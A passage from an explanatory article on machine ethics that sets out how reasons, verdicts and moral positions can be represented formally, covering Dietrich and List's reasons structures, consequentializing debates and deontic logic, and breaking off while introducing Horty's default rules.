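# How machines can represent moral reasons and compare them across moral positions

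## Reasons, verdicts and moral positions

Machine ethics is the study of how to build software and robots that behave acceptably towards people. It combines computer science with moral philosophy, and much of the work involves representing, in a form a program can use, which facts about a situation matter morally, which actions those facts support, and what the agent ought to do given all of them. Value alignment, a neighbouring field, aims to make machines' behaviour fit human values and usually focuses less on particular moral theories.

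Machine ethics has borrowed heavily from well-known moral theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, but much less from metanormative theory, which studies what such theories have in common: what a reason is, what it takes for an action to be right, and how the two connect. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) set out the main ideas of metanormative theory for AI researchers in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.) They warn that they have deliberately simplified the material and that theorists disagree about much of it.

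### A promise and a drowning child

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and you come across a drowning child. You can't both save the child and keep the promise. This version of the case comes from Knoks and Slavkovik, who take the child from Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. The philosopher W. D. Ross, in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), imagined breaking a trivial engagement with a friend to prevent a serious accident, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* has a similar case involving a café and a burning building. Hardly anyone disputes what you should do in any of these cases, which makes the drowning child a good example for studying how the answer comes about.

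The child will die unless you help, and you made your friend a promise. Each of these facts is a *normative reason*, meaning that it counts for or against an action. Normative reasons differ from *motivating reasons*, the considerations that actually move people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it whether or not she cares. Her husband's profits are her motivating reason, but they are not a normative reason for a minister to introduce a tax. Most facts about a situation, such as the colour of the child's eyes, are neither kind of reason.

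The *verdict* in the example is that saving the child is required and going to dinner is forbidden. Such a verdict is *overall*, meaning that it takes every relevant consideration into account. The two reasons are *contributory*, because each bears on the verdict without determining it. The danger to the child outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts for something. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this helps explain why you would feel you owe your friend an apology even though you did the right thing.

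A promise that your friend extracted by threats may be no reason to do anything. The coercion is then what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "disabler", a fact that matters only by stopping another fact from being a reason. Whether or not the promise was coerced, you skip the dinner and save the child, but you have something to apologise for only if it wasn't. A program that stores only the winning action cannot tell these cases apart, which is perhaps the simplest argument for giving a machine a record of reasons as well as a list of correct answers.

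Anyone programming a machine to reach moral verdicts would want to know how reasons combine into a verdict. Ross, who called contributory moral considerations "prima facie duties", thought that each arises from one aspect of an act, while one's actual duty arises from all its aspects together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) observes that this suggests some function from the partial contributions to the actual duty. Ross denied that anyone could lay down general rules for estimating which duty is more stringent, but in the same paragraph he wrote of the "greatest balance" of prima facie rightness, which strongly suggests a quantity.

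The encyclopedia entry is sceptical that duties have strengths that could settle a conflict between them. It says that calling the duty to save a life "stronger" only embellishes the conclusion, already reached, that this duty holds when the two conflict. If so, a machine cannot reach the verdict by looking up strengths, because strengths can be assigned only after the verdict is known. Other philosophers take weights more seriously. A standard principle among them is that an option is permitted if and only if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative, and required if it is the only permitted option. The principle gives the right result for the drowning child, since the reasons for the rescue outweigh the reasons for going to dinner, which makes dinner forbidden and the rescue required. But the principle may be too demanding. Whenever you spend money on yourself,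 you could have used it to relieve the suffering of very poor people. The philosopher Stephen White objects that a principle which makes you justify every such purchase against that alternative treats you as responsible for all the suffering you could have prevented.

Philosophers also disagree about which facts determine what an agent ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined a light switch which, through a freak coincidence, will badly burn your neighbour when you flip it. Given all the facts, you ought to leave the switch alone, but given only what you could possibly know, you may flip it. Some philosophers conclude that only facts the agent could know can affect what it ought to do, and others that there are two kinds of "ought". The choice matters in practice to designers because a machine can compute only with the information it has.

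### Four families of normative vocabulary

"Required", "good", "justified" and "a reason for" all express some kind of assessment, and ordinary talk about ethical machines moves freely between them. Knoks and Slavkovik sort such terms into four families:

- **Deontic:** required, permitted, forbidden, right, wrong. Saving the child is required.
- **Evaluative:** good, bad, neutral, better than. It is good that you save the child, and better than going to dinner.
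- **Fittingness:** appropriate, warranted, justified. These apply in the first place to an agent's responses. Somebody who pulls the child out because she is drowning responds fittingly; somebody who does it to look good performs the right action but does not, in the phrase that McHugh and Way prefer, get things right.
- **Reason-related:** being a reason for, being a reason against. The child's danger is a reason to jump in.

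Terms in the last family apply to facts about the situation, while terms in the others apply to actions, outcomes or responses. This classification is not settled. In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, Berker (2022) argues that the first three families are separate, whereas philosophers have long treated fittingness as a variety of one of the other two. Berker treats the place of reasons as a further question. Moral vocabulary also includes terms for virtue, vice, praise and blame, which Knoks and Slavkovik set aside as less relevant to machines.

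The difference between "good" and "right" matters because much of the engineering consists of getting from one to the other. Berker finds five differences. Goodness comes in degrees, while an action is never "somewhat forbidden" or "more required" than another. There is a neutral zone between good and bad but not between required and forbidden. If either of two antidotes will save a patient, each is permitted and neither is required, but giving antidote A is not halfway between a duty and an offence. Bad is also the opposite of good and not just its absence, whereas forbidden means only not permitted. Finally, "required" and "permitted" are what logicians call duals, meaning that an action is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted. Nothing similar holds for goodness, since it can be good to do something and also good to leave it undone.

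The remaining difference has to do with alternatives, and a case by Frances Kamm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows it well. You can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. If your sole alternative is to stand and watch, it seems that you may stand and watch. Now suppose you could also walk on to the café and keep a promise to a friend. Standing and watching becomes forbidden, because if you are not going to save the child you should at least keep your word. Whether an action is permitted depends on what else the agent could do; whether it is good does not, or not in the same way. (Knoks and Slavkovik take their list of differences from Berker but print this one the wrong way round, and they call right and wrong duals where Berker has required and permitted.)

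These distinctions affect how moral judgments can be measured. Berker criticises a much-cited study in which the psychologists Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to rate actions from 1, "forbidden", through 4, "permissible", to 7, "obligatory". He objects that it is unclear what a 3 would mean, since an action cannot be slightly forbidden. The same worry applies to any machine that gives actions moral scores. Because verdicts do not come in degrees, somebody has to supply a rule for converting scores into verdicts, for instance that the agent must take the action with the best outcome. A designer who writes that rule into the software as a technical convenience is making a substantive moral claim, which maximising consequentialists accept and many others reject.

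### Two kinds of "why"

Knoks and Slavkovik, following the philosopher Daniel Whiting, list three roles that reasons play. Reasons explain verdicts. For example, you must save a drowning child because she will otherwise die. They also justify actions, as when you cite the child's danger to your friend after turning up late and wet. Finally, they guide agents, as when a passer-by points at the water and you start running. A reason usually plays all three roles, but a fact can explain why an action was required, and someone can cite it afterwards to defend the action, even if it didn't help cause the action. This could happen with machines, since a system can produce a decision by one process and a defence of it by another.

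Explanation here means the kind of answer people want when they ask why it was wrong of Kim to arrive late, such as "because she promised to be on time". *Varieties of Normative Explanation* (Väyrynen) distinguishes this request from a request for the psychological causes of the judgement. *Normative Explanation and Justification* (Väyrynen, 2021) adds that a complete explanation of why something is wrong, good or unfair must identify features that go at least some way towards justifying certain actions or attitudes. A fully accurate account of the circuitry that led a robot to the water's edge could fail to meet this condition.

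Normative explanation involves two separate questions. The first is why it is right overall to save the child, and the answer cites contributory reasons: she is about to die, and a broken dinner date is minor by comparison. The second is why the fact that she is about to die counts as a reason at all. That answer has to come from a substantive moral theory, not from another reason in the same situation. A utilitarian will appeal to the bad consequences of her death, and a Kantian to the respect owed to her as a person. Both can give the same answer to the first question and disagree only on the second, which is why Knoks and Slavkovik describe a division of labour between the two sorts of explanation.

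If this holds up, a machine could represent the reasons in a situation, derive a verdict and report what the verdict rests on without its makers having to settle the dispute between Kant and Mill. Even a theory on which only pleasure matters fits the format, because one person's pleasure can compete with another's. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's categorical imperative and standard forms of rule consequentialism may not work by weighing competing considerations. The agreement at the upper level also depends partly on the choice of example. Someone who thinks promises matter only through their effects will see a reason to keep this one, because the friend is waiting. That reason disappears if the friend has forgotten about dinner and nobody will ever be the worse for it, although Ross would still count the promise as a reason.

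### What machine ethics has tried to encode

Early machine ethics mostly started from ethical theories. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each by the type of ethical theory it used. About half used a single type. Rules and duties were the most common, with fifteen entries, followed by consequences with nine. A 2004 paper by Anderson and colleagues appears under both headings because it described a consequentialist program, Jeremy (after Bentham), and a duty-based one, W.D. (after Ross). Two systems were particularist, meaning that they judged case by case without general principles. None relied on virtue ethics alone.

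About a quarter of the proposals mixed moral theories. When a mixture had a fixed order of priority, rules usually came first, and a typical design turned to consequences when the rules conflicted. A little under a tenth let the user choose the theory.

Each approach ran into different problems. Rules need exceptions, and they conflict. Consequences are hard to foresee and harder to measure on one scale. Virtue is hard to infer from a few actions because it depends on the reasons behind them. Tolmeijer and colleagues also say that it is hard to find a standard for testing such machines, because popular opinion varies across cultures and has been badly wrong in the past, professional ethicists disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lying.

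In an example from the same survey, a woman on the subway helps an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing. A consequentialist approves because she spares him pain and humiliation that outweigh the teenagers' amusement, a deontologist because she follows a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows benevolence and courage. A test that compared only the verdicts of three machines built on these theories would show no difference between them.

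Since that survey, reinforcement learning has become a popular way to build such agents. Designers often let people train the system or rate its behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the only justification available for what the resulting system does is "it maximized the reward", which is uninformative.

### Three problems

A *moral position* is a set of views about which considerations matter and how they rank. It can belong to a theory, a person or a group of stakeholders. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French. Two positions may both include loyalty to a parent and loyalty to one's country as moral considerations but rank them differently. They may also differ on whether loyalty to one's country matters at all. Knowing only that one position favours staying and the other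 favours leaving is not enough to tell which kind of disagreement it is.

The formal work on moral reasoning for machines faces three problems, and it has settled none of them.

*Representing reasons.* A formalism has to represent the reasons for and against an act separately from the verdict and show how they produce it. It should still count a promise as a reason when a child's danger outweighs it, but not when coercion has disabled it. One proposal uses a "reasons structure", which combines the properties that matter in each situation with a relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh others.

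*Comparing reasons across positions.* When moral positions disagree, a machine can count votes or average scores, using only the positions' outputs. It can also examine the reasons behind each position and whether they withstand objections from the others. This requires much more information and may still not produce a single winner.

A decision is justifiable when someone can state sufficient reasons for it and defend them against objections. This is separate from whether the decision agrees with the moral standard the designers picked, and a machine could pass either test while failing the other.

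## Representing a moral theory by what matters and how it matters

A machine that only had to reach correct verdicts could do without reasons, because it could look up the permitted options for each situation in a very long table. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, published in the *Philosophical Review*, Dietrich and List (2017) start from such a table and ask what would explain it. They adapt to ethics a framework they had built to explain how people actually choose, and they explain the table with a reasons structure.

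### From properties to permitted options

Dietrich and List call a choice situation a *context*, $K$, and write $[K]$ for the options available in it. A rightness function $R$ gives, for each context, the set $R(K)$ of permitted options. If $R(K)$ contains a single option, that option is required. If $R(K)$ is empty, the agent faces a moral dilemma, in which every available option is forbidden. (The basic version has no place for heroic acts beyond the call of duty, but a second function could pick out, from among the permitted options, those that a saint would choose.)

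In this framework, a property belongs to an option in a context, not to an option alone. When someone chooses a dish from a menu, for example, *vegetarian* is an option property, because a vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu. *Offers at least two dishes* is a context property, since it is true or false of the whole menu. *Most calorific* is a relational property, because the same dish can be the most calorific on one menu and not on another. Politeness is also relational, because an act can be polite in one culture and rude in another.

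A reasons structure has two parts:

- a normative relevance function $N$, which gives the set $N(K)$ of properties that matter in context $K$;
- a weighing relation $\trianglerighteq$ between sets of properties, where $S \trianglerighteq S'$ means that $S$ outweighs $S'$ or ties with it.

The only constraint on the function $N$ is that if two contexts share all their context properties, the same things must matter in both, because otherwise nothing could account for the difference. The weighing relation initially has no constraints, so it may leave some sets uncompared and may even contain cycles.

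To find the permitted options, take each available option $x$ and keep only those of its properties that matter in $K$. Call this set $N(x,K)$. Then

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for every } y \in [K]\}.$$

An option is permitted, in other words, if and only if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option.

In the case of the promise and the drowning child, suppose you can save the child, go to dinner or walk home, and the only properties that matter are *saves the child* and *keeps the promise*. The rescue has only the first property, dinner has only the second, and walking home has neither. Suppose also that {saves the child} outweighs {keeps the promise}, that both outweigh the empty set, and that every set ties with itself. The formula then permits only the rescue. If there is no child to save, the options are dinner and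 walking home, and the formula permits only dinner. The promise matters in both cases, but saving the child outweighs it in the first.

The structure can handle a promise extracted by threats in two ways. One is to drop *keeps the promise* from $N(K)$ whenever the context has the property that the friend used threats. The other is to keep $N$ unchanged and use the narrower property *keeps a freely given promise*, which dinner lacks. Both give the same verdicts, and nothing in the formalism favours either.

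Choosing the formula is also a moral choice. The formula permits an option only if its properties outweigh or tie with those of every alternative. A more lenient principle permits an option if the reasons for it are not outweighed. The two agree as long as any two sets of properties can be compared. But suppose that, for Sartre's student, loyalty to his mother and loyalty to his country are incomparable. The formula then forbids both options, leaving him in a dilemma, while the lenient principle permits either. Dietrich and List also consider permitting whichever options outweigh or tie with the largest number of available options, which rules out dilemmas. They show that the formula can produce any verdicts that the lenient principle can, by turning incomparable sets into ties. But a tie misdescribes the student's situation, because he does not think that the two loyalties weigh exactly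 the same.

### Why a ranking of options is not enough

A simpler format would rank all the options from best to worst and permit whichever available option ranks highest. The economist Amartya Sen's example of cake at a dinner party shows the problem. Politeness requires you not to take the biggest slice. If a big, a medium and a small slice are on offer, you may take the medium or the small one, but once the big slice is gone, you may take only the small one, because the medium slice is now the biggest.

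No ranking of the slices can reproduce these verdicts. Both smaller slices are permitted when the plate is full, so they would have to tie, but only the small slice is permitted once the big one is gone, so it would have to rank strictly above the medium one.

A reasons structure needs just one relevant property, *is not the biggest on offer*, with the set containing it ranked above the empty set. On the full plate the medium and small slices both have the property. On the reduced plate only the small slice has it. The weighing relation stays the same from plate to plate, and the relational property does all the work. (If there is only one slice, it is trivially the biggest, and whether you may take it depends on whether the empty set ties with itself.)

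A defender of rankings could reply that "the medium slice with a bigger one present" and "the medium slice with no bigger one present" are different options. If options are described this finely, each occurs in only one context, so one can always produce a ranking by placing the permitted options above the forbidden ones. But such a ranking only restates the verdicts. Even where rankings work, they also don't explain why $x$ is permitted and $y$ is not. One can answer that $x$ is better, but a ranking of options doesn't show what makes it better.

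### Three theories in the same format

The format is easiest to judge on complete theories. Suppose that a planner distributes welfare among three people, each entitled to 3 units, and can choose among these distributions:

| Distribution | Total welfare | Entitlements satisfied | At least 0.8 times every alternative's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 1, 1) | 14 | 1 | yes |
| B: (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 3 | yes |
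| C: (4, 4, 2) | 10 | 2 | no |

For utilitarianism, the relevant properties are those of the form "the total welfare is $w$", and a set with a higher total outweighs a set with a lower one, so only A is permitted. For a theory of entitlement satisfaction, the relevant properties are those of the form "person $i$'s entitlement is satisfied", and a set outweighs or ties with another if it contains at least as many of them, so only B is permitted. Satisficing utilitarianism permits any distribution that is good enough, which here means at least 0.8 times as good as every alternative. Its only relevant property is in the last column, and the set containing that property outweighs the empty set, so both A and B are permitted. If A becomes unavailable, C is at least 0.8 times as good as every remaining alternative and becomes permitted too, although the distribution itself has not changed.

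The same representation also covers risk, because options can be lotteries. If a theory requires maximizing expected welfare, the relevant properties have the form "the expected welfare is $w$". In a cautious theory, where only the worst possible outcome matters, they have the form "the lowest welfare level with a non-zero probability is $w$".

### Six distinctions between theories

Dietrich and List use the two parts of a reasons structure to define six familiar contrasts in moral philosophy. For each attribute, they ask whether every set of verdicts that has some reasons structure also has one with that attribute. If so, nobody could tell from a theory's verdicts alone whether it has the attribute.

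| Attribute and its opposite | Condition for the attribute | Can all representable verdicts take this form? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist / non-consequentialist | Only option properties ever matter | No |
| Universalist / relativist | The same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Agent-neutral / agent-relative | Either what matters does not vary with the agent, or no relevant property refers to the agent | Yes under the "does not vary" definition, no under the other |
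| Monistic / pluralistic | Each option has exactly one relevant property in each context | Only with artificial properties |
| Teleological / non-teleological | The weighing relation is transitive and every set ties with itself | No, unless one adds properties |
| Atomistic / holistic | Adding the same properties to both sides never changes a comparison | Only with artificial properties |

Ethical egoism shows why agent-relativity has two definitions, because the theory can be written in two ways. In the first, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses and Ben's when Ben chooses. This version is a kind of relativism because what matters varies with the agent, although each relevant property is an ordinary property of outcomes. In the second, the same thing matters for everybody, namely "the agent's own welfare", and egoism is a kind of non-consequentialism.

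A case from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows how a theory can use a property that refers to the agent. An army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim must accept. A stricter theory adds the property *involves a killing by the chooser* and ranks every set of properties that contains it below every set that does not. Jim must then decline, even though the captain will kill all ten. The same theory forbids the captain to kill them, because the killing has this property when the captain is the one choosing.

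Teleology, in this sense, means that the weighing relation can be read as "at least as good as". Some intuitions seem to rule out this reading. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued from cases in which betterness appears to run in a circle, and Dietrich and List adapt one that Alex Voorhoeve discusses. Suppose you can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. Suppose also that the options have total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, and that it is disrespectful to let one person die to spare others something trivial. Helping the billions has this defect only when saving the dying person is an alternative. If sets of properties that include the defect rank below all sets that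 don't, and welfare decides the rest, the resulting choices match every pairwise intuition and the weighing relation contains no circle. When all three options are available, the structure selects the 10,000. The circle disappears because an option has the defect only in comparison with another option. Temkin interprets such cases as evidence that betterness is not transitive.

The verdicts of satisficing utilitarianism can come from either a teleological theory that is not consequentialist or a consequentialist theory that is not teleological. Dietrich and List class satisficing utilitarianism as non-consequentialist and state that only a structure with context-related properties could represent it. By their own definitions, this seems to be a mistake. A theory can treat total welfare as the only thing that matters and have a total of $w$ outweigh or tie with a total of $w'$ whenever $w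 \geq 0.8w'$. For non-negative totals, this formula yields exactly the satisficing verdicts. Every relevant property is then an option property, so the theory counts as consequentialist. But its weighing relation is not transitive, so it is not teleological: in the example above, C ties with B and B ties with A, but A outweighs C.

Of these attributes, atomism affects a programmer most directly. Twenty relevant properties form more than a million sets, and in principle the weighing relation has to compare all of them. If the relation is additive, a special case of atomism, twenty numbers are enough, because each property gets a positive or negative weight and the weights in a set add up. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work this way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it may count in favour if one is protesting against a law that interferes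 in private life. A reasons structure can represent Dancy's view, but only by comparing combinations of properties one by one.

### Where a disagreement lies

We can use the two parts of a reasons structure to describe what two moral positions disagree about. Suppose that Anna, Boris and Clara consider the drowning child. Anna thinks that saving the child and keeping the promise both matter, and that the rescue outweighs the promise. Boris agrees about what matters but thinks that the promise outweighs the rescue. He and Anna share $N$ but differ over the weighing relation, so they reach different verdicts. Clara thinks that only welfare matters, so she disagrees with Anna about $N$, but they reach the same verdict in this case. Their verdicts can differ in other contexts, such as the forgotten dinner.

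Two positions may also give the same verdicts in every possible context and differ only in how they explain them. This is true of the two versions of satisficing utilitarianism and of the two versions of egoism.

The same difference between two moral positions can often be represented either as a difference in what matters or as a difference in how it matters. Dietrich and List discuss a theory on which parents should promote all children's welfare but give their own child's welfare double weight. They apply it to two fathers, Alf and Bert, who each have one child. One representation gives Alf and Bert the same relevant properties but different weighing relations, which requires an extended framework where the weighing relation can vary with the context. Another keeps a single weighing relation and adds "the agent is Alf" and "the agent is Bert" to the relevant properties. A third uses the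 properties "the welfare of the agent's child" and "the welfare of the other child", so that both what matters and how it matters are the same for the two fathers. All three representations give the same verdicts. Whether Alf and Bert disagree about weights, or disagree at all, therefore depends on which properties the modeller chose, and a machine's report of where two positions differ partly reflects that choice.

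### The same verdicts for different reasons

Ethicists have discussed for decades how moral theories can agree in their verdicts but differ in their explanations, mostly because of attempts to turn every moral theory into a version of consequentialism, which philosophers call *consequentializing*. The philosopher Jamie Dreier described the method in 1993. It treats whatever features of an action matter in a non-consequentialist theory as part of the action's consequences, so that, for instance, the breaking of a promise becomes a bad consequence of the act that breaks it.

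Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* divides the procedure into two moves. The first is to count as a consequence everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including that she performed it. This is not enough on its own. Suppose Paula can enable Robert to keep two promises by breaking one of her own. If kept promises are good, two are better than one, so Paula must break hers, which many non-consequentialists would forbid. Making Paula's promise more valuable does not help, since Robert would then have to break his promises for the sake of hers. The second move is therefore to make goodness relative to agents, so that the outcome in which Paula keeps her promise is better relative to her, while the outcome in which Robert keeps his is better relative to him.

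Whether the recipe always works depends on which kinds of property a theory may use and still count as consequentialist. Dreier and Douglas Portmore, another defender of consequentializing, allow properties that refer to the agent, so the theory that forbids Jim to kill counts. The recipe still fails in the cake case, because the relevant property there depends on what else is on the plate. One could allow properties of that kind too, but Dietrich and List point out that if we keep adding kinds, every theory with a reasons structure will count as consequentialist and the label will no longer distinguish anything.

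The procedure also works in reverse, to give utilitarian verdicts a non-consequentialist explanation. One could write a separate DO or DON'T for each case, which produces something the philosopher Shelly Kagan compared to a shopping list. Baumann suggests that Ross's prima facie duties could make the list more respectable. A theory can keep a general duty not to lie and hold that other duties outweigh it in exactly the cases where utilitarianism calls for a lie. The theory then needs an explanatory principle. Portmore's example is a Kantian who holds that respecting humanity as an end in itself amounts to giving equal weight to each person's interest in the greatest total utility.

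If several explanations fit a moral theory's verdicts, the verdicts underdetermine the theory, much as observations can underdetermine a scientific theory. Dietrich and List draw this comparison with the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on science. Dreier thinks it matters very little which explanation is correct. On his view, calling an outcome good means hardly anything beyond what it implies about choice, so a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are like Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature.

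Dietrich and List reply that this is the moral equivalent of instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are only tools for predicting observations. They argue that anyone who attaches significance to reasons ought to reject it, because a moral theory is supposed to explain why acts are right as well as list the right ones. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to care about explanations to someone who doesn't. Baumann complains that the two say relatively little about why the rival explanations are incompatible, and he tries to fill the gap. Even if an act treats people as ends exactly when it has the best outcome, "right because it respects people" and "right because it has the best outcome" give different grounds for its rightness. The equivalence is symmetric, so it can't capture the one-way relation that "because" expresses. He also borrows an example from the philosopher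 S. Andrew Schroeder about Frances Kamm's view that constraints on harming people rest on persons' inviolability, a status that no action can increase or reduce. A consequentialist copy of her theory can assign a bad value to each violation, but that is a different claim from hers. Baumann thinks these arguments shift the burden of argument but don't refute Dreier.

Other critics object to the recipes themselves. Robert Nozick called such manoeuvres gimmicky, and Paul Hurley argued that in a consequentialized theory the ranking of outcomes may be an "explanatory fifth wheel", because we have to consult the original theory to find out what the ranking should be. Baumann, in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, replies that this concerns how philosophers found the new theory, not whether it is true. Someone could have arrived at the same ranking independently, by adjusting judgments about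 acts and judgments about outcomes to fit each other. He concedes that examples constructed without a recipe would be more convincing. His main example of this kind is Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, in which Parfit argues that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism converge. Many philosophers reject parts of that argument. In separate work, Baumann uses underdetermination to raise a sceptical challenge to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

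The dispute matters less than it may seem to somebody building a machine, who has grounds to care about its reasons structure even if Dreier is right that only verdicts count in the end. Dreier's claim concerns theories that agree in every possible context, but a test covers only finitely many. Two systems that agree in all the tested contexts can have different reasons structures and give different verdicts on the next case.

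### What the representation theorem establishes

Dietrich and List prove that a rightness function has a reasons structure behind it if and only if it satisfies one condition. The condition is stated in terms of a set of *admissible* properties, meaning those that could conceivably matter. An option's profile in a context is the complete list of admissible properties it has there. The condition is that an option $x$ must be right in a context if, for each option $y$ available there, including $x$ itself, there is some context in which an option with $x$'s profile is right while an option with $y$'s profile is available. Roughly, if a profile is permitted alongside each rival profile on some occasion, it must also be permitted when all those rivals are available together.

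The cake case shows how the theorem works. Suppose the only admissible properties are the weights of the slices. The medium slice was permitted on the full plate, where the small one was also available, so the condition implies that it is permitted on the reduced plate too. It isn't, so no reasons structure built from weights alone can produce the verdicts. If *is the biggest on offer* is also admissible, the conflict disappears, because the medium slice has a new profile on the reduced plate, and no slice with that profile was ever permitted when the small one was available.

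One direction of the proof also shows why every representable theory has a universalist version. It uses a structure in which every admissible property is relevant in every context, and one profile outweighs or ties with another if an option with the first was ever right when an option with the second was available. If the condition holds, this structure returns the original verdicts. But it explains little, because it treats every admissible property as relevant and takes its weighing relation from those verdicts.

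If every logically possible property is admissible, any rightness function has a reasons structure, even one whose permitted options were picked at random. The admissible properties then include being option $x$ in context $K$, which only one option in one context has. To build the structure, we stipulate that each right option's property of this kind outweighs or ties with that of every available option. The existence of a reasons structure is therefore no evidence that a theory or a machine has genuine reasons.

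Dietrich and List acknowledge that one must commit, at least provisionally, to a view about which properties are admissible before asking whether some verdicts have a reason-based representation. They suggest admitting only properties that are natural, simple or salient to human beings, but they give no test for any of these. This restriction also keeps the labels "monistic" and "atomistic" from becoming empty, since without it anyone could bundle whatever matters about an option into a single super-property.

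### Which facts count as reasons

Even with a sensible list of admissible properties, the verdicts may not determine which ones belong in $N$. In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz gives an example about ordinary preferences. You prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same preference. Schwarz finds no informative account of what puts a property in $N$. One could define the properties in $N$ as the agent's reasons, but then the framework could not also be an analysis of what reasons are. He regards the framework as essentially multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool for scoring options by their attributes, except that the relevant attributes can change between contexts.

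Schwarz's other, more fundamental objection is that the framework models what ultimately matters but leaves out the everyday reasons that connect an action with it. For example, rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it is raining whether you carry one or not. Carrying the umbrella is preferable because you stay dry.

The drowning child raises the same problem. The reason people would normally give for rescuing her is that she is in the water, which is true of the situation whichever option you take. The reasons structure given earlier instead contains *saves the child*, which is a property of the rescue. Knoks and Slavkovik find it tempting to identify reasons with normatively relevant features of the situation, which fits ordinary speech better than it fits a set of properties that options have. A robot using a reasons structure would need another component to infer "jumping in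 would save her" from "there is a child in the water", and the framework assumes that this inference has already been made.

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) proposes a different format, designed for machines. It describes a theory by who or what deserves moral consideration, whether actions or consequences matter more, and a list of principles, each of which defines something good or bad, such as lying to those who deserve consideration. A principle can cover the agent, everyone else or both, which makes egoism and altruism easy to represent. The format requires at least one kind of being that matters, to exclude moral nihilism. A reasons structure has no such requirement, so it permits everything if $N$ is empty in every context and the empty set ties with itself.

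*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) finds that, despite Dietrich and List's earlier work, a large gap remains between how philosophers discuss reasons and how decision theorists model choice. Its own framework describes the propositions that a decision-maker would consider well-grounded after taking all the relevant arguments into account. A reasons structure does not represent such arguments. If Boris thinks that keeping one's word outweighs saving a life, the structure records that ranking but cannot represent Anna's objection to it or his reply.

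## Deriving obligations from conflicting reasons

A reasons structure does not represent how people infer what they ought to do from facts such as a promise or a child in the water. Inferences about obligation are the subject of *deontic logic*, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system in 1951, but the version that later became standard cannot represent conflicting obligations without contradiction.

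### Conflict in standard deontic logic

In standard deontic logic, $O(A)$ means that it ought to be the case that $A$, and it is true if $A$ holds in every morally acceptable world. Two of the axioms matter here:

- Axiom K: if $O(A \to B)$ and $O(A)$, then $O(B)$.
- Axiom D: if $O(A)$, then not $O(\neg A)$.

Suppose that you ought to meet your friend, that you ought to save the child, and that you can't do both. Then:

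1. $O(\text{meet})$, because you promised.
2. $O(\text{save})$, because the child is in danger.
3. $O(\text{save} \to \neg\text{meet})$, because in every possible world where you save the child you miss the dinner.
4. $O(\neg\text{meet})$, from 2 and 3 by axiom K.
5. Not $O(\neg\text{meet})$, from 1 by axiom D.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that you ought to hold the child's head under water.

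Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but lines 1 and 4 still combine into an obligation to meet your friend and not meet him. Since everything follows from meeting him and not meeting him, everything becomes obligatory. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) shows that a more careful repair, combining two obligations only when it is possible to fulfil both, also fails. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to meet him. The first obligation implies that you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal, since meeting him is one way to do that. You can also do it without meeting him, so we may combine it with the second obligation, and then the only way to fulfil both is to throw Sam into the canal.

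We can't give up combining obligations, because we often need to combine them to work out what someone ought to do. In another of their examples, the law requires Smith to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion requires her not to join the military. She ought to perform alternative service, which follows from the two obligations together but from neither alone.

A defender of the standard system can reply that $O$ stands only for overall verdicts. Line 1 is then false, because your only obligation is to save the child. This reply is consistent, but somebody has to reach the verdict before writing it down, and the logic doesn't help with that. The many logicians who deny that obligations conflict also can't deny that *reasons* do, because a reason only counts for or against an act and doesn't settle what you ought to do.

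### Rules with exceptions

Horty's own solution draws on *default rules*, which Raymond Reiter introduced in artificial intelligence in 1980. A default rule lets a reasoner draw a conclusion as long as nothing known rules it out. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains that each of Reiter's rules has a prerequisite, a consequent and one or more "justifications", which must be consistent with what the reasoner already believes. For example, if we know that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

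Horty simplified these rules and added a ranking, and he applied the result to ethics in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and a later book of the same name. In the version that appears in Horty's talk *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, a theory has three parts:

- $W$, a set of background facts;
- $D$, a set of default rules $\delta$ of the form $X \to Y$, where $X$ is the premise and $Y$ the conclusion;
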